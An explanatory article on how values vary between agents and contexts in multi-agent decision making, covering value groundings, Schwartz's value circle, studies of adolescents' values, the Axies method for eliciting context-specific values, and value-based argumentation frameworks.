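# Agent-dependent and context-dependent values in multi-agent decision making

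## Values, priorities and context: what can vary

Multi-agent systems research is the branch of computer science that deals with several decision-makers, or agents, acting in a shared setting, whether they are people or software. In this literature, a value is an abstract aim, such as safety, privacy or speed, by which an agent judges its options. Values are agent-dependent when two agents in the same situation give them different importance, and context-dependent when one agent gives them different importance in different situations. Both kinds of variation matter when building software that acts for people, because a program with fixed priorities will suit some users badly, and may suit the same user well at some times and badly at others.

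### The basic terms

Researchers have never agreed on what a value is. In *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) compare ten definitions, which variously call a value a belief, a conception, a principle or a conviction. Without choosing among these, they adopt the point on which most of the definitions agree, that values guide behaviour by marking some actions or outcomes as desirable for a person or a group. The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz adds that a value transcends specific situations, which seems to conflict with context-dependence. The two ideas are compatible if a value's aim stays the same across situations while its exact meaning and importance change, which is roughly the position Osman and d'Inverno reach.

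*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver choosing between two routes to the same destination. One is a short trip through a congested city centre. The other follows a highway, takes slightly longer and burns much less fuel. The choice involves two values, efficiency and sustainability. For a computer to use them, someone must supply a grounding, a rule for scoring how well each option serves each value in a given domain. Here the grounding scores efficiency by travel time and sustainability by fuel use. The scores are negative, and those nearer zero are better. The city route gets −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the highway gets −2.1 and −1.2.

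The driver's value ordering is her ranking of the values from most to least important. Her value system is her preference among the routes, which follows from how much importance she gives each value. The same value ordering can lead to different route preferences. If she counts efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability, the totals are −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the highway, so she takes the highway, even though the city route does better on efficiency, the value she ranks first. If she counted efficiency three times as heavily, the totals would be −7.4 and −7.5, and she would take the city route. Efficiency ranks first in both cases, but the ranking doesn't specify how much of one value she will give up for the other.

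Context means the features of a situation that change which values matter or how much. In *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025) use the purpose of a trip as an example, since a driver may judge the same routes differently on business and on holiday. They define a contextual value system as a mapping that gives an agent a value system for each context.

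### Relevance, meaning and importance

People's values can seem to differ for at least three reasons. People may be considering different values, they may mean different things by the same word, or they may mean the same thing but give it different importance.

Relevance is the easiest of these to overlook, because general lists of human values already exist. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (2023) criticises such lists as too generic for practical use, and treats finding the relevant values as a separate task from estimating how each person ranks them. Osman and d'Inverno's fieldwork supports this. Doctors at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona began with four values that the medical profession already shares: beneficence (preventing harm and providing benefits), non-maleficence (not causing harm), autonomy and justice. Cost efficiency, pain control and quality of life were then added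 through conversation. Osman and d'Inverno also report that firefighters' values in Costa Rica were categorically different from those in Catalonia.

The meaning of a value also varies between communities. For a community of single mothers who used uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks, fairness meant balanced give and take, so nobody should keep asking for help without ever offering any. That rule made no sense for a second community, in which volunteers supported older people who seldom gave help themselves. There, fairness meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. Osman (2025), in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, makes the same point about income inequality, which economists measure with the Gini index, the Palma ratio, the Theil index and many other formulas.

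The relative importance of values can vary. In the hospital case, all three doctors in one discussion agreed that, at least in their own hospital, justice comes first, followed by non-maleficence, autonomy and then beneficence. Three doctors are a tiny sample, and colleagues elsewhere might accept the same definitions but reverse the order.

Osman and d'Inverno (2023), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, built a formal model in which a value's relevance, meaning and importance can all change with context. The model represents each value as a taxonomy, a diagram with an abstract label such as "fairness" at the top, narrower concepts beneath it, and properties that a computer can check at the bottom. The fairness diagram for uHelp has three of these properties. The first compares a member's requests for help with her offers, the second compares her requests with the number of times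 others chose her to help, and the third checks whether tasks are spread evenly among volunteers. Each node has an importance between −1, for outright opposition, and 1. A parent node's importance is the average of its children's.

When a community moves to a new context, it keeps the diagram and resets the importances. In the worked example, the group supporting older people gives 0 to both properties about requests and 0.9 to the even spread of tasks. The single mothers like this new property and revise their own importances to 0.8 for requests against offers, 0.7 for the even spread, and 0 for the other property about requests.

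The model treats relevance as a special case of importance, since a node with zero importance is irrelevant. It treats meaning in much the same way, one level further down the diagram, where both communities care about fairness but differ over which of its properties count. This keeps the model simple, but whether two groups disagree about what fairness means, or agree on its parts and weigh them differently, then depends on how far down the diagram one looks. The properties are also easy to define incorrectly. The paper's formula for balanced give and take awards a higher score the more a member's requests exceed her offers, which is the reverse of what the single mothers wanted.

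### Why most models hold meaning fixed

Most formal models are less permissive. They assign one grounding to a whole society and let only importance differ from agent to agent.

The main reason for agreeing on what values mean is to make agents' priorities comparable. Suppose two members of a mutual-aid group each give fairness an importance of 0.7, but one means balanced give and take and the other means an even workload. Their equal numbers don't show agreement, because they measure the importance of different things. Different units can cause the same problem. If one driver's efficiency score is in hours and another's is in minutes, rating efficiency "twice as important as sustainability" commits them to very different trade-offs. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, therefore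 call a consensual grounding, or shared meaning for each value, necessary for interpreting and comparing agents' value systems. They cite medicine as a field where people nearly agree on meanings, and the World Values Survey as evidence that the importance people give to values differs between countries.

Their method for testing this assumption is to ask each agent which of two courses of action better serves a given value, then count how often the shared grounding gives a different answer. A high rate of mismatch would show that the society has no common meaning for that value.

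It is less clear how often the assumption of shared meanings holds. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) argues that it is reasonable within a society but may fail in multicultural ones. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, describe a factory that pollutes a region but also brings it jobs. One person defends the factory because it is good for the community, while another opposes it because pollution is bad for the community. A model that defines "good for the community" only as clean air would underestimate how much the defender cares about her neighbours, because it would treat a disagreement about what the value means as a difference in how much it matters to each person. This risk seems tolerable for professions with codified principles but serious for fairness.

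### Changed priorities and changed facts

A driver who takes the motorway on dry days and a slower road in the rain may have the same priorities in both cases, because rain changes the consequences of each choice. Suppose she always gives speed and safety equal weight. On a dry day, the motorway scores −2 for speed and −1 for safety, and the slower road scores −3 and −1. The totals are −3 and −4, so she takes the motorway. In the rain, the speed scores stay the same, but the safety scores fall to −4 for the motorway and −2 for the slower road. The totals are now −6 and −5, so she takes the slower road.

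Formal models can represent agents' priorities separately from their context. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues extend the route problem to a sequence of decisions. One part of their model describes the world, including the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and a separate part describes how important each value is to each agent. Norms and their enforcement belong to the description of the world. If drivers slow down after a city introduces a speeding fine, that alone is not evidence that they now care more about safety.

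Some published examples of context-dependent values do not pass this test. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* describes a person who generally values freedom over safety but puts safety first during a pandemic. Her priorities may have changed, but an evening in a crowded bar is also much more dangerous during a pandemic than before it, so someone with constant priorities might stay home too. To tell the difference, one would have to hold the consequences fixed and ask whether she would now give up more freedom for the same reduction in risk.

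The business trip is a harder case. A driver hurries to a meeting but takes her time on holiday. If efficiency is grounded in minutes on the road, her priorities have changed. If it is grounded in the harm done by arriving late, her priorities may be the same on both trips, since lateness does more harm when a client is waiting. Whether the difference counts as one of priorities or of facts therefore depends partly on the grounding, and a modeller who describes consequences in more detail will find fewer changes of priority.

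*Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) draws a related distinction in the theory of choice. On this account, a decision-maker attends to some properties of the options and ignores the rest. Her choices can depend on context because different properties matter to her in different contexts, or because a property she always cares about is a relation between the option and its surroundings. An example of the second case is a diner who always orders the second-cheapest wine. She may order different bottles in different restaurants, but her motive is the same.

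People can also compromise on their values. Tzeng and Dignum imagine an employee who values honesty and transparency, but whose manager tells him to withhold information from a client during negotiations. If he complies, they would call it a short-term compromise, since people tend to return to their values over longer periods.

This matters because software often has to infer people's values from their choices alone. If an assistant interprets a driver's wet-weather detour as a lasting priority on safety, it will recommend the slow road in sunshine too. If it instead gives safety extra weight whenever it rains, it will make the subtler mistake of counting the rain twice, once in the danger of the road and again in the driver's supposed priorities.

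### Two people, or one person twice

The test for agent-dependence is to put two people in one situation, and the test for context-dependence is to put one person in two. The two can combine. Suppose Ana ranks speed above ecology on business trips and ecology above speed on holidays, while Ben ranks speed first on both. On a Tuesday morning they look like people with the same values. In August they do not. Whether Ana and Ben "have different values" has no answer until someone names the situation, and no single adjustment for "holiday" will fit them both. This is why Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues let importance depend on the agent and the context together, while they keep the grounding common to everyone. (How far real people vary in these ways is a question for psychology, which has evidence of both.)

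Examples in the literature often mix agent-dependence with context-dependence. The uHelp communities count as two contexts in Osman and d'Inverno's framework, but they also consist of different people. The same is true of firefighters in Costa Rica and Catalonia. An example that isolated context-dependence would compare the same group of volunteers across different kinds of work.

Groups can hold values as well. Osman and d'Inverno allow a community, an organisation or a whole culture to have its own taxonomy, which describes the group as a whole and need not match any member's. They also have a notation for what one party believes about another's values. Such beliefs can be wrong, and these mistakes probably cause a great deal of ordinary conflict.

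### Value-aware agents, and whose ranking they should follow

A program can behave well without representing any values. One that learns to imitate considerate people may act considerately, but nothing inside it corresponds to privacy or fairness, so nobody can give either one more weight for a particular user. Researchers call agents value-aware if they represent values explicitly and reason with them. Osman's definition requires a system to identify and understand a person's value system, abide by it, and explain its own behaviour and that of others in terms of it. She notes that research on such explanations remains underdeveloped.

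In their work with Hospital del Mar, for example, Osman and her collaborators have been compiling patient cases, each with the patient's state, an action, and the change that followed. Doctors mark whether the action promoted, demoted or did not affect each of the four medical values, and an algorithm then searches for the formulas that best fit their judgements. The researchers aim to build a tool that gives staff feedback on how their possible actions align with those values.

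Such a tool needs somebody's ranking, and Tzeng and Dignum list the choice of whose values to follow among the unsolved problems of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. They argue that researchers should treat alignment as a multi-agent problem from the start, because a system that serves a city's planners, developers and residents has no single user whose priorities it could adopt. Osman and d'Inverno think the answer depends on the domain. A company might fix the values of an assistive robot in advance, an elected board of medics might decide for a hospital, and the members of uHelp might vote. Fire departments already face this problem with people. Osman reports that new trainees usually arrive with their own value systems, and she proposes simulations to bring these closer to the department's.

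Choosing whether to use a person's values or a board's does not settle whether their priorities should change with the situation. The three doctors in Barcelona ranked justice first and beneficence last, but this leaves open whether an artificial agent should apply that ranking equally to a waiting list for routine surgery and to a patient who has just stopped breathing.

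## How people's values differ with person and situation

Psychologists disagree about whether a person keeps one ranking of values across situations or forms a new ranking as situations change. Shalom Schwartz developed the best-known account of the stable ranking, and researchers on both sides use his questionnaires.

### Schwartz's circle of values

Schwartz distinguishes values by the goals behind them. For example, the goal of achievement is personal success by social standards, while the goal of conformity is to restrain impulses that would upset others or break norms. His original theory has ten values, which a 2012 refinement divides into nineteen. He arranges them in a circle, where acting on one value tends to help its neighbours, which share a motive with it, and hinder the conflicting values on the opposite side.

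| Region of the circle | Values | Opposite region |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction, stimulation | conservation |
| Self-enhancement | achievement, power | self-transcendence |
| Conservation | security, conformity, tradition | openness to change |
| Self-transcendence | benevolence (care for people close to oneself), universalism (care for all people and for nature) | self-enhancement |

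The tenth value, hedonism, sits between openness to change and self-enhancement.

According to this theory, people everywhere recognise the same values but rank them differently, and both individuals and cultures have characteristic rankings. These values also apply across situations. The encyclopedia entry *Values Theory and Research* gives the example of obedience, which can matter at work, at school, in sports, and among family or strangers.

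According to i2Insights' *Understanding values* (2022), a value influences action when it is both important to the person and relevant in the context, and most choices involve a trade-off between several values. The theory therefore doesn't predict that people will always act on their highest value. Someone who ranks benevolence above achievement may still think only about achievement during an exam, because an exam offers few chances to help anyone. A fixed ranking can produce quite different behaviour in different situations, though it is disputed whether the ranking itself changes.

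### The case for several rankings

Seligman and Katz argued in 1996 that a person's ranking of values can change with the issue, because people construct a ranking for each one. Heath (2004), in *Investigation of Dynamic Value Hierarchy in Environmental Issues*, recounts their example of a person who opposes capital punishment but supports abortion. She puts the sanctity of life above the state's freedom to take a life when considering capital punishment, but puts a woman's free choice above the sanctity of life when considering abortion. Seligman and Katz conclude that her ranking has changed between the two issues.

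The example is weaker than it looks, because both of her opinions would follow from a single ranking with women's free choice at the top, the sanctity of life in the middle and the state's freedom to kill at the bottom. Her ranking has reversed only if the woman's freedom and the state's freedom count as the same value. Whether they do depends on how finely one divides the values, as with the meaning of fairness in the uHelp communities.

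Experiments offer better evidence, and most of them measure people's rankings, intervene, and measure again. Seligman and Katz had participants write an essay about an issue, and other researchers had them analyse their reasons for holding a value. These studies show that thinking about a topic can change how people rank their values, but not how much rankings change when no experimenter is involved.

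Public opinion researchers disagree in a similar way. Earlier researchers held that Americans use one set of political values to judge economic welfare, another for cultural issues and a third for foreign policy. Goren, Schoen and colleagues (2016), in *A Unified Theory of Value-Based Reasoning and U.S. Public Opinion*, argue instead that two of Schwartz's broad values, self-transcendence and conservation, guide opinion in all three areas.

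### The same teenagers at home and at school

Researchers can look for changing priorities more directly by asking people about the same values in several roles. Daniel, Schiefer and Knafo (2012), in *One and Not the Same*, surveyed 2,350 adolescents from the majority populations of Israel and Germany. Each participant rated twelve items on a six-point scale, three for each of four values: achievement, benevolence, conformity and self-direction. They rated the full set once as a family member, once as a student, and once as an Israeli or a German. The researchers dropped anyone who gave every value the same rating in at least one role, which left 2,008 participants.

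The researchers then correlated the ratings of each value across contexts. All the correlations were positive, from .21 to .60, with an average of .42 in Israel and .52 in Germany. Teenagers who cared more than their peers about politeness at home usually did at school too, but there were many exceptions.

These correlations compare people with one another, so they don't reveal whether anyone's own ranking changed. Suppose three teenagers rate two values in two settings:

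| | Politeness at home | Independence at home | Politeness with friends | Independence with friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noa | 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Jonas | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Emre | 4 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

All three put politeness first at home and independence first with friends. Yet in both settings, Noa cares more about politeness than the other two do, and Emre cares more about independence. The correlation across settings is 1 for each value.

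Psychologists use "rank-order consistency" for a steady position among one's peers, "ipsative consistency" for a steady ordering of values within one person, and "absolute consistency" for a steady level of importance. In the invented example, rank-order consistency is perfect even though every teenager's own ordering has reversed. General priorities can stay stable while local ones shift if, for example, a setting moves everyone's ratings in the same direction and leaves the differences between people intact.

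Real settings seem to shift people's values in the same direction. In earlier research, Daniel and Knafo found that adolescents gave achievement high importance and benevolence low importance as students. As family members, they stressed conformity, tradition and benevolence, and gave less importance to self-direction. In a companion study of 3,497 adolescents, *Value Differentiation in Adolescence*, Daniel, Schiefer and colleagues (2012) examined how much the importance of values differs between contexts, which they call value differentiation.

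The observed correlations are well below 1, probably both because settings also move people in different directions and because the questionnaire is noisy. The average reliability of the scales, measured by how well the items for each value agreed with one another, was .65. At that reliability, even teenagers who never changed position among their peers would produce correlations of only about .65. Dividing the observed averages by .65 gives rough corrected figures of .65 for Israel and .80 for Germany, which suggest more stability than the raw figures do.

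Daniel and colleagues put more weight on context. In a pilot, 48 adolescents answered the same questionnaire twice, 24 days apart, and their two sets of answers correlated at .49. That is about as high as the correlation between different contexts in the main study, where participants answered everything in one sitting and could remember their earlier answers. Daniel and colleagues conclude that participants deliberately gave different answers for different contexts. This is plausible, but one would also expect a retest correlation of .49 from a noisy questionnaire.

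Their second study surveyed 2,380 minority adolescents, of whom they kept 2,016. They were Arab citizens of Israel, Turkish immigrants in Germany, and immigrants from the former Soviet Union in both countries. Across family, school and country, the correlations resembled the majority's, from .14 to .63. These adolescents also rated their values as members of their ethnic group. In Israel, those ratings correlated positively with their ratings in the other contexts, between .19 and .48. In Germany, the ethnic-group ratings of conformity and self-direction correlated negatively with those in the other contexts, between −.23 and −.41. Teenagers there who cared more than their peers about conforming as Turks or as Soviet immigrants tended to care less than their peers about conforming as Germans, students or family members.

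Daniel and colleagues suggest that for these teenagers, conforming to a minority culture is an act of independence from everyone else. If so, conformity differs between contexts in meaning rather than importance. But a Turkish teenager's family presumably shares much of the minority culture, so this explanation would lead us to expect conformity in the family to go with conformity in the ethnic group, and the two were negatively correlated. The language of the questionnaire might have contributed, since Turkish participants answered in German while Arab participants answered in Arabic. But most immigrants from the former Soviet Union answered in the majority language in both countries, and the negative correlations still appeared only in Germany.

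### Why priorities differ

Culture affects which values people learn to put first. For example, Germany scores higher than Turkey or the former Soviet countries on intellectual autonomy and egalitarianism. Culture may also affect how much people's priorities change between contexts. Adolescents from the majority group in Germany were more consistent across contexts than those in Israel on three of the four values, with no clear difference on conformity. Daniel and colleagues cite research suggesting that people in more autonomous societies are less sensitive to context. However, many other differences between Israel and Germany could explain the result, since only these two countries were compared.

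People face different demands in different roles, such as student and family member. Adults also report holding different values as parents than in general.

The importance people give to a value also depends on what is at stake. In two surveys of residents of Victoria, British Columbia, with 225 and 284 participants, Heath described a conflict between protecting the environment and economic gain. He varied the details of the situation and asked each person to judge the importance of both values every time. The immediacy of the environmental damage changed these judgements most, followed by the person's self-interest and then by social norms. Norms had an effect only when people had to decide in public rather than privately.

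As with the driver in the rain, some of these shifts may reflect changed facts rather than changed priorities, since neglecting the environment does more harm when damage is imminent. The same may be true when people decide differently in public, because other people's disapproval is itself a consequence of the decision.

Participants also rated the two values in general, without a scenario. Heath's more useful finding is that the more strongly they endorsed a value in these ratings, the less the situation affected their judgement of it. Judgements shifted most among those who endorsed neither value strongly. Those who endorsed both mostly stayed with protecting the environment, although Heath had expected them to feel torn and pay close attention to circumstances. On this account, a person's judgements in particular situations vary within limits set by her general ranking of values, and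 the limits are narrower for values she holds firmly.

In political research by Braithwaite, which Heath reviews, people who endorsed neither of two broad social values, harmony and security, were the most likely to say that their answer depended on the situation. Heath's account would predict this, though the result rests on a single questionnaire item.

Different situations also bring different values to mind. According to i2Insights, people seldom think about their values in everyday decisions and usually become aware of them only when two values they cherish conflict. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) distinguish a person's broad hierarchy of values, which changes over years, from the values active in a particular judgement, which depend on context and predict that judgement especially well. A recent experience can make one value easier to think of, and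 this influence fades over time. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments in which deliberate attempts to change people's reported priorities had small to medium effects. The effect of one 30-minute intervention was still detectable four weeks later, so these changes don't always fade quickly.

### Finding the values that matter in a situation

To respect people's priorities, an agent needs a list of values to ask about or look for. Schwartz's ten values are a natural starting point, but they can be hard to apply in practice. For example, a town planning its energy supply would probably learn more by asking residents to choose between energy independence and an unspoilt landscape than between security and self-direction.

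*What Values should an Agent Align with?*, by Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, presents Axies, a method for listing the values specific to a context. Software selects from what people have written about an issue, and a small group of annotators reads the selection, infers the values behind it, and agrees on a list.

The input is a collection of opinions from one context. Liscio and colleagues used two Dutch consultations from spring 2020, in which citizens explained their choices between policies. The consultation on relaxing COVID-19 restrictions produced 59,461 opinions, and the one on energy policy in the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân produced 3,221.

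In the first phase, exploration, each annotator works alone. The 59,461 opinions are too many to read, so a language model converts each one into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, and the software uses these lists to measure how different any two texts are. For each unread opinion, the software finds the distance to the nearest item among the opinions the group has already seen and the values this annotator has listed. It then shows the annotator the opinion with the largest distance, which is the one least like anything so far. For example, from a comment that somebody has to keep the economy going, an annotator might infer the value "economic prosperity" and add keywords such as "stability" and "bankruptcy". She stops when a run of new opinions no longer changes her list. In the study, this took a little over an hour on average and produced about 11 values for COVID-19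 and 13 for energy.

In the second phase, consolidation, the annotators combine their lists. The software shows them two values at a time, starting with the most similar pair. They can merge the two, reword them to make the difference clearer, or leave them unchanged. Consolidation took each group 105 to 120 minutes per context.

Finally, the annotators write a defining goal for each value and check the list against Schwartz's main features of values. Liscio and colleagues removed one of these features, that values transcend contexts, because Axies is meant to find values that may apply only in some contexts.

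### General and context-specific lists compared

In 2022 Liscio and colleagues compared lists made this way with Schwartz's ten values. Two groups of three researchers each used Axies on both contexts, producing four lists of 9 to 14 values. The COVID-19 lists included mental health, economic security and belonging to a group. The energy lists included landscape preservation, energy independence and technical reliability.

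Two graduate students with a policy background then rated how much it would help a policymaker to know citizens' preferences about each value. They did not know which list a value came from. Finally, 72 online workers rated how clear the values were and marked which ones they saw in a sample of 100 opinions per context. Three workers marked each opinion.

The table gives the differences as Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1. It is the chance that a score from the context-specific lists is higher than one from Schwartz's list, minus the chance that it is lower. A positive delta means the context-specific lists tended to score higher.

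| Measure | COVID-19 | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness for policy | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Clarity | −0.37 (not significant) | −0.74 |
| Values marked per opinion | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Agreement between workers | 0.43 | 0.39 |

The context-specific lists did better on everything except clarity. Workers found the energy values harder to understand than Schwartz's, which have been refined over decades, but they recognised the context-specific values more often in what people had written and agreed more about where they appeared. Agreement was still low for every list, and poor on average for Schwartz's. The context-specific lists had a larger advantage for policy on energy, a narrow subject, than on the pandemic, which affected most parts of life, so general values applied to more of it.

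Some of this advantage comes from the study's design. The workers marked opinions from the same collections that the annotators had used to build their lists, which favored the context-specific values over a list written without reference to Dutch energy policy. A fairer test would use new opinions about the same issue, perhaps from another town. The expert ratings come from only two people, who discussed their disagreements before rating a second time. All the annotators and experts were highly educated, aged 20 to 35 and living in the Netherlands.

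Liscio and colleagues also checked whether the two groups of annotators had found similar values. Every value on one list shared at least one marked opinion with some value on the other list for that context. This is a lenient standard, since a single shared opinion satisfies it, but some matches are easy to see, such as one group's "economic prosperity" and the other's "economic security."

The values also did not divide neatly between contexts. The experts rated fairness, which came from both the pandemic and the energy work, above the midpoint for both contexts. They rated a few context-specific values, such as control for COVID-19 and equal opportunities for energy, below the midpoint for their own context. The workers' judgements supported part of Schwartz's theory. When rating how easy values were to tell apart, they gave 1.67 out of 5 to conformity and tradition, which are neighbours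 on his circle, and 5 to conformity and self-direction, which are opposites. The evidence favours context-specific lists for practical decisions but gives no reason to abandon the general theory.

### From a list to a person's priorities

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* divides value inference into three steps. The first, identification, produces the list of values. The second, estimation, works out how each person ranks them, often by learning from choices. The third, aggregation, combines those rankings into one for the whole group.

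Mistakes can pass from one step to the next. The paper gives the example of a public consultation on pandemic rules, where software estimates that a participant called Amber has very different priorities from the group. The list of values may lack one she cares about, or the software may have misinterpreted her behaviour. She may also reject the conclusion that she differs from the group, in which case the method of combining rankings needs review. If her priorities really are unusual, nothing needs fixing. The ranking alone doesn't show which of these cases applies, so Amber's software prompts her with questions about them.

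People's values are hard to estimate because every source of evidence has a weakness. Questionnaires tend to get hypothetical answers that may not match what people do. Actions are real but ambiguous, since people with different values may do the same thing. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* therefore recommends considering the reasons people give along with their choices, and having software prompt them to reflect, for example by asking why they supported a proposal.

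### When the conversation moves the priorities

This recommendation assumes that a conversation with software reveals priorities without changing them. Rahman and colleagues tested a similar assumption in a preregistered experiment, released as a preprint in September 2026.

The researchers gave 200 American adults three dilemmas, one at a time. In one, a person has to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner is happier. Participants wrote advice for the person in each dilemma and then completed a 19-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. Nobody had AI help with the first and third dilemmas. Before writing advice on the second, 150 participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 with each. The researchers instructed the models to help people reason without recommending anything or promoting any values.

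The other 50 participants, the control group, read a fixed text of about 350 words and could not reply to it. A model had compiled this text from the outputs of the same three systems, and the text restated considerations already in the dilemma. The experiment therefore compares talking to a language model with reading AI-written text, and does not measure the effect of AI compared with no AI.

Rahman and colleagues measured how much people valued openness to change and self-enhancement, which the researchers call personal focus, relative to conservation and self-transcendence. Compared with the control group, personal focus rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, based on ratings from 1 to 6. These shifts were 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, about as large as those in earlier experiments that deliberately targeted values. Nearly all of the change came from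 self-enhancement. Participants' concern for others hardly fell when measured without adjusting for how highly they rated everything.

The difference from the control group had almost disappeared by the questionnaire after the third dilemma, a stage that took about six minutes in all. The remaining gaps ranged from −0.06 to 0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. Part of the convergence came from the control group, whose personal focus rose by about 0.11 points over the same period, while scores in the three conversation groups fell by 0.20 to 0.27. The shift was short-lived, but the experiment can't show exactly how long it lasted or whether regular use would prolong it.

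The cause is also uncertain. People in the conversation groups spent a median of 3.7 minutes longer on the second dilemma, so extra time to think may have contributed. Unlike the fixed text, the live models could also raise considerations that the dilemma left out. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models passed on an emphasis on individual achievement that other researchers have found in the models' outputs, but did not test this. How favourably participants rated the AI did not predict how much their priorities changed.

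Even a brief shift is a problem for software that estimates people's values by talking to them, because it would make the estimate when the distortion is greatest. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring people's priorities before the conversation or separately from it, or asking again after a delay.

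## Ranking values by argument and logic

Software can use arguments and logical rules, instead of arithmetic, to turn a person's priorities into decisions. This approach comes from research on practical and legal reasoning, where two people can agree on the facts, find no mistake in each other's logic, and still disagree about what to do.

In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon (2003) gives the example of a dispute over taxes, which some people want to raise to promote equality and others want to lower to promote enterprise. Both sides may accept that each policy would have its promised effect and that equality and enterprise are both good, and disagree only about which matters more. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2021), in *Value-based Argumentation*, explain such disagreements with an idea from the philosopher John Searle. Beliefs have to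 fit the world, and since there is only one world, questions of fact have right answers. When people decide how to act, however, they are trying to make the world fit what they want, and rational people can want different things.

### Arguments, attacks and audiences

In 1995, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung modelled a debate as a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. A set of arguments is a defensible position if its members don't attack one another and together counterattack every outside attacker. Dung was most interested in what he called preferred extensions, which are defensible positions that can't be enlarged without becoming indefensible.

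In Dung's model, an attack always succeeds unless some other argument defeats the attacker. Bench-Capon thinks this suits disputes about facts but not disputes about what to do. His value-based argumentation framework therefore adds a list of values, a label for the value each argument promotes or defends, and a set of audiences, each an agent or group identified by how it ranks the values.

An attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. Otherwise the attack succeeds, even when both arguments promote the same value, and the attacker is said to defeat its target. The attacks are the same for all audiences, but which ones succeed can depend on how an audience ranks the values.

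To work out what an audience accepts, one first deletes the attacks that fail for it. One then accepts every argument that has no remaining attacker, discards the arguments those defeat, and repeats until no arguments are left. This gives exactly one position as long as no circle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value. A circle with two or more values always breaks, because it contains an attack by an argument with a lower-ranked value on one with a higher-ranked value, and that attack fails.

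### Hal, Carla and the insulin

Bench-Capon's main example is a case from legal theory. Hal has diabetes and loses his insulin in an accident that wasn't his fault. He will soon fall into a coma, so he runs to the home of Carla, who is also diabetic. She isn't home, so he goes in and injects some of her insulin. Was he justified, and does he owe her compensation?

| Argument | Content | Value | Attacks |
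|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Hal may take the insulin, because people may use others' property to save their own lives | life | none |
| Rights | It is wrong to infringe other people's property rights | property | necessity |
| Compensation | If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights | property | rights |
| Poverty | Nobody should die for being poor, so Hal could take the insulin even if he couldn't pay, and need not pay even if he can | life | compensation |

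Dung's original model handles this case badly. Nothing attacks the poverty argument, so it defeats the compensation argument. The rights argument is then unopposed and defeats the necessity argument. Under this model, it would be wrong for Hal to take the insulin at all because his defender argued that he need not pay for it.

For an audience that ranks life above property, the rights argument's attack on the necessity argument fails, because the rights argument promotes property and the necessity argument promotes life. The poverty argument still defeats the compensation argument, so the rights argument survives too. This audience accepts the necessity, rights and poverty arguments, and concludes that Hal may take the insulin and owes nothing.

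For an audience that ranks property above life, the poverty argument's attack on the compensation argument fails. The compensation argument then defeats the rights argument, since both concern property, and the necessity argument stands because only the rights argument attacked it. This audience also concludes that Hal may take the insulin, but requires him to pay for it.

Each audience accepts two arguments, one of which attacks the other. The life-first audience accepts both the necessity argument and the rights argument. Atkinson and Bench-Capon regard this as an advantage, because it separates refuted arguments from those people acknowledge but do not act on. That seems right here, since Hal did infringe Carla's rights, though for a good reason. It is less satisfactory for the property-first audience, which makes Hal pay but also accepts the poverty argument, under which he need not.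 *Revisiting Preferences and Argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2011) uses a stricter rule in a related framework, where a failed attack still counts as a conflict, so no single position can include both arguments.

### Conclusions that every audience accepts

Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, and subjectively acceptable if only some do. An argument that no audience accepts is indefensible. In the insulin case, the necessity and poverty arguments are objectively acceptable, while the rights and compensation arguments are subjectively acceptable. "Objective" here means that a conclusion holds under every ranking of the listed values, not that it is morally true.

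The two audiences accept the necessity argument for different reasons. One thinks that life outweighs property, and the other thinks that payment resolves the property problem. A friend of Hal's could therefore persuade a neighbour who ranks property first that Hal did nothing wrong, without having to change her ranking. People accept an argument only if it succeeds on their own ranking. But in a joint deliberation, nobody's ranking automatically decides the matter, so the group must also look for one that everyone can accept.

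Such agreement can be fragile. Suppose someone objects that Hal endangered Carla's life by using her insulin. This argument also concerns life, so it defeats the necessity argument for both audiences unless another argument defeats it. Bench-Capon uses the compensation argument to counter it, on the grounds that proper compensation would keep Carla out of danger, but this works only for the property-first audience. Oddly, only people who rank property above life now accept that Hal may use the insulin to save his own life.

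A fact can restore the agreement. If Carla has plenty of insulin, Hal has not endangered her. Bench-Capon treats fact as a special value that every audience must rank first, because audiences can choose to prefer life to property, but ignoring how much insulin Carla has would be wishful thinking. If the parties dispute how much she has, the two factual claims attack each other and each audience has two defensible positions. Someone trying to persuade a doubter can't just choose the claim that suits their case, because the doubter may believe the other one.

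Working out what one audience accepts is quick, but checking every audience may be slow, because each strict ordering of the values is a different audience. Two values have only two such orderings, while Schwartz's ten values have 3,628,800. Many debates allow shortcuts, but no known method stays fast in every case as the number of values grows. Bench-Capon expects most disputes to involve only a few values.

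### When the situation is a reason for a ranking

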